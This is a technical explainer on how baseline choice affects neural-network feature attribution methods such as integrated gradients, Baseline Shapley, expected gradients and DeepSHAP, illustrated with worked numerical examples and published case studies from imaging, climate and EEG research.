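# Choosing baselines for neural network attribution methods

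## What a baseline is and why attribution needs one

A neural network turns an input with many parts, or features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries of a medical record, into an output, such as the probability of a disease. Feature attribution methods explain a single output by giving each feature a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed. An attribution is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if the feature lowered it.

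To say that a feature raised or lowered a model's output is to make a comparison, so most attribution methods need a second input to compare with. This second input, called the baseline, represents missing information. For photographs, a common choice is an all-black image. Someone has to choose the baseline, and different choices can give different explanations of the same prediction.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of contributions, one per feature, relative to a baseline. They justify the comparison by pointing to how people assign blame. Someone who blames ice for a car crash is comparing the icy drive with the same drive on a dry road, where the crash would not have happened. The baseline is the network's equivalent of the dry road.

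### Why the gradient is not enough

The most direct way to score features is to use the network's gradient, which requires no baseline. The gradient at a given input has one slope per feature, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. Training a network already relies on gradients, so they are quick to compute, and they were one of the earliest ways to mark important pixels in an image.

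An input's slope is different from its contribution to the output, though. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, matter when deciding where to put the next dollar. But of the final $115,000, the first investment supplied $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes a local attribution and the split of the total a global one. The global attribution uses a baseline of having invested nothing.

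In a nonlinear network the slopes can fail more badly, because of saturation. The output often flattens once a feature is strong enough, and the slope there is zero however much the feature matters. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so a gradient-based attribution to x is also zero, even though the rise in output from 0 to 1 is due entirely to x.

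Deleting features one at a time and watching the output does not solve the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs whose output rises with their sum and stays at 1 once the sum reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, because the other input is enough to keep it at 1. The slope of the output with respect to each input is also zero. Deletion and slopes therefore both give each input a score of zero, even though setting both inputs to 0 would lower the output to 0.

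Large networks behave in much the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a baseline image gradually turns into a photograph. The score of the correct class rises early, while the photograph is still faint, and then barely changes. A gradient taken at the finished photograph therefore captures almost none of that rise.

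### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects the slopes along the whole way from baseline to input. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and xᵢ for the value of feature i. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, with a number α that runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so that the point reached at α is x′ + α(x − x′). At each point it takes the slope of the output with respect to feature i. It averages these slopes over the line and multiplies the average by the distance that feature i has travelled:

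IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the saturating function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x receives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In the two-input network, each input receives ½.

The scores add up in both cases because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

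1. Follow the output along the line by defining g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)). Then g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x).
2. By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum, over all features, of the slope for that feature times the speed at which the feature moves: g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′).
3. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0). Integrating the sum in step 2 term by term gives exactly the integrated gradients of the features. Hence Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

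The kinks in ReLU networks don't invalidate the argument as Sundararajan and colleagues state it, because it requires only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere.

Completeness is a useful bookkeeping rule, but it holds for any baseline, so it cannot be used to distinguish a good baseline from a bad one. The same is true of the other axioms behind the method. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from a short list of such axioms that the straight line is the natural path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new results that single the method out within a class of attribution methods. Such theorems establish how to divide the difference between two inputs, but someone still has to choose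 the second input, which is the baseline.

### The Shapley value

A second family of methods comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its players. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each with the amount by which the total rises on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is what the group S can earn by itself and there are n players, the value of player i is

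φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not include i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group, and the first is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

When Shapley values are used to explain a model, the features are the players, and the value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in S are known. The simplest value function uses a single baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) call this method Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Features in S keep their values from the input, all others take their values from the baseline, and v(S) is the model's output on this mixture. The resulting scores also satisfy completeness, because adding the features one at a time, in any order, turns the baseline into the input.

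Baseline Shapley switches features from their baseline values to their input values one by one, while integrated gradients moves them all together, so the two methods can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ the full credit of 1 because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. Under the Shapley rule, switching either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the feature switched second gets the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The methods differ more clearly in how much computation they need. An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output on all 2ⁿ mixtures of baseline and input values for n features, which is infeasible for an image with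 thousands of pixels, whereas integrated gradients usually needs only 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

Two other widely used methods also depend on a reference. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network once on a reference input and records each neuron's activation. It then passes the differences between the actual input's activations and these reference activations back through the layers, dividing the whole change in the output among the input features. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, computes Shapley values with a value function that averages the model's output over the unknown features, so its attributions are relative to the model's average output rather than its output at one chosen input.

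Even gradient × input, the popular shortcut of multiplying each slope by the feature's value, implicitly uses a baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it amounts to measuring differences from an input of all zeros.

### A model small enough to check by hand

A model with two features makes the role of the baseline visible:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂

Suppose the two features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. We want to explain why the input (3, 1) gives the output 2² + 1 = 5.

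If the baseline is the average input, (0, 0), the output there is 1, which leaves a difference of 5 − 1 = 4 to divide between x₁ and x₂. (The model's average output differs from its output at the average input. This difference, the Jensen gap, causes problems for mean baselines that come up later.) Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), x₁ equals 3α and the slope for x₁ is 2(3α − 1) = 6α − 2, which averages 1 for α between 0 and 1. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 gives x₁ an attribution of 3. The slope for x₂ is always 1 and the distance is 1, so x₂ receives 1. The attributions sum to 4, the full difference.

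Baseline Shapley gives the same answer. The four mixtures have outputs f(0, 0) = 1, f(3, 0) = 4, f(0, 1) = 2 and f(3, 1) = 5. Switching x₁ adds 3 and switching x₂ adds 1, whichever goes first. The two methods agree because this model adds a function of x₁ to a function of x₂. Gradient × input does worse. At (3, 1) the slopes are 4 and 1, so it attributes 12 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. These sum to 13, but the output rose by only 4 from the baseline.

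Moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the attributions, although the model and the input stay the same. The output at this baseline is 0, so the difference to divide between the features is 5. Along the new line, the slope for x₁ is 4α, which averages 2, and x₁ changes by 2, so it receives 2 × 2 = 4. Feature x₂ still receives 1, and the two attributions sum to 5. The table adds two more baselines.

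| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (−2, 0) | 9 | −5 | 1 | −4 |

A baseline therefore determines both the total that the attributions have to explain and how that total is divided among the features. Two baselines can give the same total but divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. The baselines (1, 0) and (0, −1) both have an output of 0, but one attributes twice as much to x₂ as the other does. With the baseline (−2, 0), even the sign of x₁'s attribution flips, because changing x₁ from −2 to 3 lowers the output from 9 to 4 before x₂'s contribution is added.

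The division of credit depends even more on the baseline when features interact. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of the product x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the total is still 1, but x₂ receives all of it because only x₂ differs from its baseline value. They regard each answer as valid for its own baseline.

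Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. For this model, if the computer takes the slope at the end of each step, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, then 20 steps from the baseline (0, 0) give x₁ an attribution of 3.45 instead of 3. The attributions then sum to 4.45 instead of 4, which indicates that more steps are needed. With 300 steps the error falls to 0.03.

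### Missingness

Absence is easy to define in a game, because a player can be left out of the group. But a network computes its output from a complete set of numbers, so an image classifier cannot run on a photograph with a pixel left out. Researchers call the problem of representing an absent feature missingness.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, formalize the problem. A model is a function of all its features, but a removal-based explanation needs a second function that accepts any subset of features, ignores the rest, and agrees with the model when nothing is missing. The model does not determine this second function, and the 26 existing explanation methods they examined supply it in many different ways. Some set missing features to zero or to a default such as gray. Others blur part of the image, draw replacement values from data, or fill in plausible content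 with a generative model. A few train a separate model for every subset of features. This avoids the need for replacement values, but ten features already have 1,024 subsets, and the explanation then describes a whole collection of models instead of the one in use.

The network treats any filler value as real input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a medical model that has learned, correctly, that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For this model, a blood sugar of 0 signals an emergency, so 0 is a poor stand-in for "not measured". And if a patient's record did contain a 0, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline would give blood sugar an attribution of exactly 0, because the feature would not change between baseline and input.

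Fillers can cause a network to make errors even when they cover nothing important. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained an image model to detect brain tumors in scans. The model correctly classified one scan as "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, although the tumor was still visible. Across many scans, the errors tended toward "healthy". Researchers call this systematic shift missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and masked inputs.

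Sridhar and colleagues keep the black patches and correct the model's output instead. They fit a small linear layer on top of the frozen model to make its predictions on masked inputs match its predictions on intact ones. On the brain scans, this improved the feature rankings from SHAP and from LIME, another method that works by masking. The attributions then describe the model together with its correction, which may be acceptable for getting a reliable ranking but less so for auditing the original network.

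## Single fixed baselines

The simplest way to represent missing features is to use one complete input as the baseline for every feature. For a photograph, this could be a black image, an image in some other color, an altered copy of the photograph or random noise. Each choice relies on an assumption about what an image with no information looks like, and a wrong assumption produces a recognizable error.

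Black is still the usual choice. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compares several methods that integrate along a path and uses a black baseline for all of them, "following standard practice".

### Why a feature at its baseline value gets no credit

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between its input value and its baseline value. If the two values are equal, the attribution is zero, however steep the slope. A small difference also shrinks the attribution. If two pixels have the same average slope, but one is 0.02 from its baseline value and the other is 0.9 away, the second pixel's attribution is 45 times as large.

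Baseline Shapley also gives zero attribution to any feature whose input value equals its baseline value, because switching between identical values leaves the model's output unchanged, regardless of the order in which features are switched. For the earlier two-feature model, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, at the input (3, 1) with baseline (3, 0), both methods give x₁ an attribution of 0 and x₂ an attribution of 1, even though lowering x₁ from 3 to 1 would cut the output from 5 to 1.

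This happened in the earlier blood-sugar example, where a fatal reading of 0 received no attribution. The same problem appears in a photograph in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, where integrated gradients with a black baseline leaves the black parts of a killer whale unmarked. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) call this problem baseline blindness in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*.

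The baseline value stands for "missing", so the formula correctly gives no credit to a feature with that value. This causes a problem when a real, informative value happens to equal the baseline.

A strip of six pixels, three black (0) and three light (0.8), shows how the common baselines differ. The model adds up the six values, so every slope is 1 and each attribution is exactly xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The blurred baseline replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbors, as if the strip continued in the same shade past both ends.

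| Baseline | Baseline values | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| White | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 |
| Farthest image | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Blurred copy | 0, 0, 0.27, 0.53, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0, −0.27, 0.27, 0, 0 |
| One noise draw | 0.62, 0.07, 0.91, 0.34, 0.78, 0.15 | −0.62, −0.07, −0.91, 0.46, 0.02, 0.65 |

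In any linear model, the attribution of a feature with weight wᵢ is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that the more familiar wᵢxᵢ is correct only when the baseline x′ᵢ is zero.

### Zero and black

Using a black image as the baseline assumes that darkness means nothing is there. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that a black image contains no objects and that image networks give it scores near zero. They also warn that a near-zero score isn't enough. For example, tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope could reduce the network's score for "elephant" to zero. If this image were the baseline for explaining an elephant prediction, the attributions could reflect artifacts of the altered photograph. The baseline should therefore contain no signal.

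*Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of how baselines affect tests of explanations, notes that black or gray patches look empty to a person but still carry information for a network, because their effect on the network depends on the images it was trained on. Kavak and Wachinger add that a black baseline shifts the brightness of the whole image. Every point on the line between this baseline and the photograph is a darkened version of the photograph, and some researchers argue that a network's gradients are unreliable on such unusual images.

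A zero baseline is not always black. Many pipelines rescale pixel values before the network receives them. In Kavak and Wachinger's experiments, the values run from −1 to 1, so black is −1 and a baseline of zeros would be medium gray. If the pipeline instead subtracts each feature's average, a zero baseline is the average input, which has the separate problems of mean baselines. A paper that reports only "a zero baseline" therefore doesn't specify which input the baseline represents.

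For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zero. No real word has an embedding of all zeros, so this baseline isn't a valid input. They argue that it works anyway because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, and zero is the extreme case.

### Another constant color

Changing the baseline color changes which pixels get little or no credit. With a white baseline, the black pixels in the strip get the most credit in absolute value, and the light ones get little. A medium gray baseline (0.5) would still give credit to black and white pixels but would hide gray objects. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* lets readers pick a baseline color for a photograph, and pixels of that color drop out of the explanation, even where they belong to the main object.

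A constant color can still be a sensible baseline if it is irrelevant to the question being studied. For instance, someone studying how a network recognizes black animals could use green if green surroundings don't affect the prediction. But this requires knowing in advance which colors are unimportant, which the attribution was meant to help determine.

### The image farthest from the input

The maximum-distance baseline is designed to remove the blind spot. It sets each pixel value to the farther end of the valid range, so a dark value becomes 1 and a light value becomes 0. The distance |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| is then always at least half the range, so no pixel can receive zero attribution just because it matches the baseline.

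But the baseline no longer represents missing information. In the strip, it is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, a high-contrast negative of the input with the edge in the same place. The negative of a photograph also keeps the outlines of its objects. The attributions then explain why the network responds differently to a picture and its negative, which is rarely what people want to know.

The switch at the middle of the range causes another error. A pixel value of 0.49 has a baseline of 1, and a value of 0.51 has a baseline of 0. If both have an average slope of 1, their attributions are −0.51 and +0.51, with opposite signs even though the two pixels look identical to a person.

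### A blurred copy

The use of a blurred baseline is based on the assumption that the information in an image lies in its detail, so blurring the image removes that information. This matches how people think of an obscured picture. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* takes the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who used blurring to delete parts of an image.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. In an area of even color, that average equals the pixel's own value, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the area gets no credit. Only pixels that differ from their surroundings can get credit, which in the strip are the two pixels on either side of the edge. On a photograph of a bird, a blurred baseline would give more credit to the outline and feather texture than to a smooth patch of yellow, even if the network relied mainly on the yellow.

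The user also has to choose how much to blur. With a light blur, the object remains recognizable, so the network may already give the baseline a high score, leaving little to explain. A very heavy blur reduces the picture to nearly its average color, so the baseline has the same blind spot as a constant color. Blurring can still work better than a zero baseline. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), the benchmark score of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs rose from 0.156 with a zero baseline to 0.304 with a blurred one.

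### One draw of random noise

A noise baseline assumes that a missing pixel could have had any value. The uniform version draws each value independently from the whole valid range. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that a noise image, like a black one, represents the absence of objects, but they expect a black baseline to give cleaner pictures of edges.

A noise baseline hides pixels at random rather than hiding one color throughout the image. The fifth pixel in the strip has a value of 0.8 and its baseline happened to be 0.78, so it gets an attribution of only 0.02. The pixels on either side have the same value and slope but get 0.46 and 0.65. These differences come only from the random draw, and another draw would produce a different pattern. A uniform draw between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so in this model each attribution typically varies by about that much across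 draws.

Gaussian noise baselines come in two versions. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* centers the noise on the photograph, so x′ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is therefore −εᵢ, except where values are clipped to the valid range, so the factor that multiplies the average slope, including its sign, depends only on chance. If the noise is weak, the object also remains visible in the baseline.

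Kavak and Wachinger instead center the noise on medium gray, with a standard deviation of 1, and clip values to the range from −1 to 1. About 16 percent of the noise values fall below −1 and become exactly black, so a fully black color value in the input still has about a one-in-six chance of getting no credit. Even so, a single noise baseline matched or outperformed baselines and paths from large generative models in their tests, and averaging over several noise baselines did better still.

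### Different baselines answer different questions

For photographs, people usually want a baseline that means "nothing", but in climate science there may be several meaningful baselines. Mamalakis and colleagues used four to explain one prediction. They trained a small network on climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The network took a map of one year's temperatures at 10,512 points from a single simulation and estimated the global average temperature for that year across all 80 simulations, so it had to ignore the natural fluctuations in any one of them. Its average error was about 0.07°C on simulations held back from training.

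Mamalakis and colleagues used integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, to explain the network's prediction of 15.4°C for a map of 2022. The two methods produced almost identical attribution maps when they used the same baseline, but the maps changed greatly when the baseline changed.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the most credit |
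|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

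With the zero baseline, the attributions explain why the Earth is not at 0°C, and much of the explanation is the heat of the tropics. With the 1850–1880 baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century, and the Himalayas, which matter little with the zero baseline, matter a great deal. A scientist studying global warming with the default zero baseline would have missed them. The zero map was also unlike anything in the training data.

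A large difference from the baseline does not guarantee a large attribution, because attribution also depends on the slope. The simulated year 2025 had a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, so temperatures there differed sharply between input and baseline, yet the region received little attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to treat El Niño as a fluctuation and ignore it, as the task required.

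They think the choice is simpler in classification because the classes already supply the contrast, so a single baseline with no information should be enough. The killer whale example suggests that this is too optimistic, since a black image may favor no class and still hide the black parts of the animal.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied the same dependence in a system small enough to draw. The Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of a fluid heated from below, is a standard example of chaos in weather research. Three equations govern its three variables:

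dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Over time, the system settles into a butterfly-shaped set of states, called an attractor, and moves unpredictably between its two lobes. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the three variables a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly. They then applied integrated gradients to states across the attractor. They defined each input variable's importance as the sum of its absolute attributions across the three forecasts.

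With the average state as the baseline, the two lobes looked roughly alike, and all three variables had little importance near the center. Higgs and colleagues then moved the baseline to an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe, without changing the network or the method. Importance fell almost to zero for states near the new baseline and grew toward the center and the right lobe. A variable can therefore look important just because its value is far from the baseline. Higgs and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an attribution map without knowing its baseline.

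Zero is a poor default here as well. The point x = y = z = 0 is an equilibrium of the equations, but it is unstable and lies off the attractor. In the original units, attributions relative to zero therefore explain departures from a state that the system never visits.

### A case where the baseline seemed to matter little

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, report a more reassuring result. They trained a network to detect depression from electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from 19 scalp electrodes. The network correctly classified about 91 percent of the 140 participants, half of whom were patients and half healthy controls. According to the methods section, they ran integrated gradients with two baselines, one of zeros and one of Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of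 the training data. They found that the ranking of the electrodes remained "reasonably stable".

The stability figures are weak evidence that the choice of baseline is harmless. It is unclear which baselines they refer to, because the results section instead compares a zero baseline with baselines specific to each subject. To produce the rankings, Šarčević and Frid also took absolute values and averaged them over time, recordings, people and five separately trained networks. This removes signs and moment-to-moment detail, where random noise would have the most effect. They had also standardized each channel, so the zeros and the noise had roughly the same center. Still, the study suggests that a broad ranking of 19 electrodes can stay stable under a change of baseline that would visibly alter a single explanation.

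### The case for a fixed baseline

Using a single baseline takes less compute than using many. Integrated gradients with 100 steps requires 100 gradient evaluations for one baseline and 10,000 for 100 baselines. A constant baseline also gives the same explanation every time, whereas the explanation from a noise baseline changes with the sampled noise.

A single fixed baseline is also easy to inspect, because anyone can look at it, run the network on it and check the output. Higgs and colleagues consider having to choose it an advantage, because the choice makes the question explicit. Users of gradient × input, by contrast, can easily overlook its built-in zero baseline.

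In some fields, zero is a meaningful reference. For the investor in the earlier example, zero meant investing nothing. Weather researchers often express data as standardized departures from the long-term average, so zero means normal conditions.

Even a crude zero baseline can expose a fault in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues used one to explain a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. This led them to a flaw in the network's design, which made it treat atoms alike if they were of the same type and had the same number and kinds of bonds.

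Users who prefer a constant color can also check whether it misses important pixels by running the method twice, once with black and once with white, since no pixel value equals both. If a region gets no credit with the black baseline but a lot with the white one, the network may be responding to the region's darkness.

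## Averaging attributions over many baselines

Averaging the attributions from a black and a white baseline gives one score per pixel, and the average can include many more baselines. The usual approach is to use a reference distribution to represent missing information, draw many baselines from it, compute attributions for each, and average them. The distribution is usually the training data. For a medical model, this means comparing a patient's blood sugar with other patients' readings rather than with zero.

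### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, named this method expected gradients. Write D for the reference distribution and 𝔼 for an average. The attribution of feature i is an average over baselines x′ from D and over positions α spread evenly between 0 and 1:

EGᵢ(x) = 𝔼[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

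For a fixed baseline, averaging over α gives ordinary integrated gradients. Averaging over baselines as well gives expected gradients. Random draws can approximate both averages at once:

1. Draw a baseline x′ at random from the training data.
2. Draw α at random between 0 and 1, and compute the point x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Compute the gradient of the output at that point, and multiply each feature's slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
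4. Repeat with new baselines and positions, and average the results for each feature.

Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, the input is (3, 1), and the first draw is the baseline (−1, 0.5) with α = 0.25. The interpolated point has x₁ = 0, where the slope of f in x₁ is −2. The input and baseline differ by 4 in x₁, so the draw contributes −8 to the attribution for x₁. The slope in x₂ is always 1, so the draw contributes 0.5 to the attribution for x₂. If the next draw is (0.5, −1) with α = 0.8, it contributes 7.5 and 2. The averages after two draws are −0.25 and 1.25, while the exact attributions are 2 and 1. Single draws are very noisy, so the method needs many of them.

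Erion and colleagues wanted attributions they could compute quickly enough to use during training, so that they could penalize networks whose attributions had unwanted properties, such as very different scores for neighboring pixels. Integrated gradients would have added dozens or hundreds of gradient evaluations per example at every training step. With expected gradients, one draw per example was enough, because the errors average out over many steps. Explaining a single prediction after training takes more draws, and they used 100 for their own attribution maps.

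### What the attributions add up to

Completeness carries over from integrated gradients:

1. For each baseline x′, the integrated gradients sum to f(x) − f(x′).
2. Averaging over baselines leaves f(x) unchanged and turns f(x′) into the average output, 𝔼[f(x′)].
3. The sum of the averaged attributions equals the average of the sums, so Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − 𝔼[f(x′)].

We can average the attributions for the two-feature model without sampling. Its features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A baseline (b₁, b₂) gives x₁ an attribution of 4 − (b₁ − 1)². The average of (b₁ − 1)² is the variance, 1, plus the squared distance from the mean to 1, which is also 1, so x₁ receives 4 − 2 = 2 on average. Feature x₂ receives 1 − b₂, which averages 1. The attributions sum to 3, which equals the model's output for the input, 5, minus its average output, 2. With the average input as the only baseline,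 x₁ received 3, which is higher by 1 because of the Jensen gap.

### Why DeepSHAP averages too

Shapley values lead to the same procedure. Suppose the value function v(S) keeps the known features S at their input values, fills in the rest by marginal sampling, which takes them from rows of the data without regard to the known features, and averages the model's output. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove that the resulting Shapley value is the average of the Baseline Shapley values for the individual rows:

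1. For a single row x′, let v(S; x′) be the output when the features in S come from the input and the others from x′. Then v(S) is the average of v(S; x′) over all rows.
2. The Shapley formula takes a weighted sum of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), with the same weights for every row.
3. The order of summation doesn't matter. Computing the weighted sum for each row and then averaging over rows gives the same result as averaging first, so φᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) Σ φᵢ(x, x′), where |D| is the number of rows.

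This works because marginal sampling uses the same rows for every group S, which conditional sampling does not.

The result changed DeepSHAP, which originally ran DeepLIFT with the average input as its only reference. Chen and colleagues show that using this single reference is wrong for nonlinear models. Their version runs DeepLIFT once per baseline and averages the attributions. The proof justifies the averaging, but DeepLIFT still only approximates the Shapley value for each baseline. The proof also assumes marginal sampling, so it doesn't show whether that is the right way to represent missing features.

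### Blind spots and random artifacts

Averaging prevents a feature from losing all its credit just because it matches one baseline. In the earlier strip of three black and three light pixels, with a model that adds up the pixel values, baselines of uniform noise between 0 and 1 give each black pixel an average attribution of −0.5 and each light pixel 0.3. Averaging 100 draws reduces the typical random error in a pixel's attribution from about 0.29 to about 0.03.

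A medium gray pixel (0.5) would still score zero, because in a linear model, averaging attributions over baselines gives the same result as using the average baseline. In a nonlinear model, the two can differ. If x₁ were 0 in the two-feature model, its attribution would be 0 with the average baseline but 1 − 2 = −1 with expected gradients.

Chen and colleagues tested how averaging affects dark pixels, using a network that classifies small photographs. They explained its predictions for three pictures of dark objects: a plane, a horse and an ostrich. Dark pixels received little credit with a black baseline, even though the pictures contained many of them, and integrated gradients showed the same bias. Dark pixels received a large share of the credit when 1,000 random training images served as baselines. The test confirms that averaging removes the bias against dark pixels, but it doesn't establish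 that the new scores are accurate.

Kavak and Wachinger provide broader evidence from three image datasets and two networks. They removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell, then put the pixels back in the same order and measured how quickly confidence recovered.

| Baselines | Removal score (lower is better) | Restoration score (higher is better) |
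|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Images from the dataset (expected gradients) | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| One Gaussian noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| 16 Gaussian noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 |

The 16 noise images needed 16 times as many gradient evaluations as one, so Kavak and Wachinger also tested 16 different paths from a single noise image, which needed the same number. Averaging over baselines did significantly better in 40 of 48 comparisons and significantly worse in one. The advantage over a black baseline is harder to interpret because the test fills removed pixels with the dataset's average color. That color is usually closer to the center of the noise than to black, which may favor the noise baselines.

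On synthetic data with correlated features, Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmark scores. The margins were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but that calculation assumes the 18 scores are independent, when they are variations of one test on related data.

### What an average can hide

Attributions with opposite signs cancel when averaged. In the two-feature model, x₁ received 4 with the baseline (1, 0) and −5 with the baseline (−2, 0). If the reference distribution consisted of these two baselines in equal proportion, x₁ would average −0.5, while x₂ would average 1 because it receives 1 from both. Feature x₂ would look twice as important as x₁, although x₁ had a much larger effect in each comparison.

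Averaging absolute values instead would give x₁ a score of 4.5, which is the size of the feature's effect in a typical comparison, regardless of its direction. The absolute value of the average, 0.5, is the size of the feature's net effect relative to the reference distribution.

Averaging absolute values also breaks completeness. With normally distributed baselines, the averages are 2.82 for x₁ and 1.17 for x₂, which sum to 3.99, while the gap to explain is only 3. Averaging absolute values also gives credit to ordinary values. If x₂ were at its average of 0, its signed attributions would average 0, but their absolute values would average about 0.80.

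Attribution maps for images usually show the absolute value of the average attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sums each pixel's attributions over the color channels and takes the absolute value only at the end. On such a map, a pixel whose positive and negative attributions cancel looks the same as one that has no effect on the network's output.

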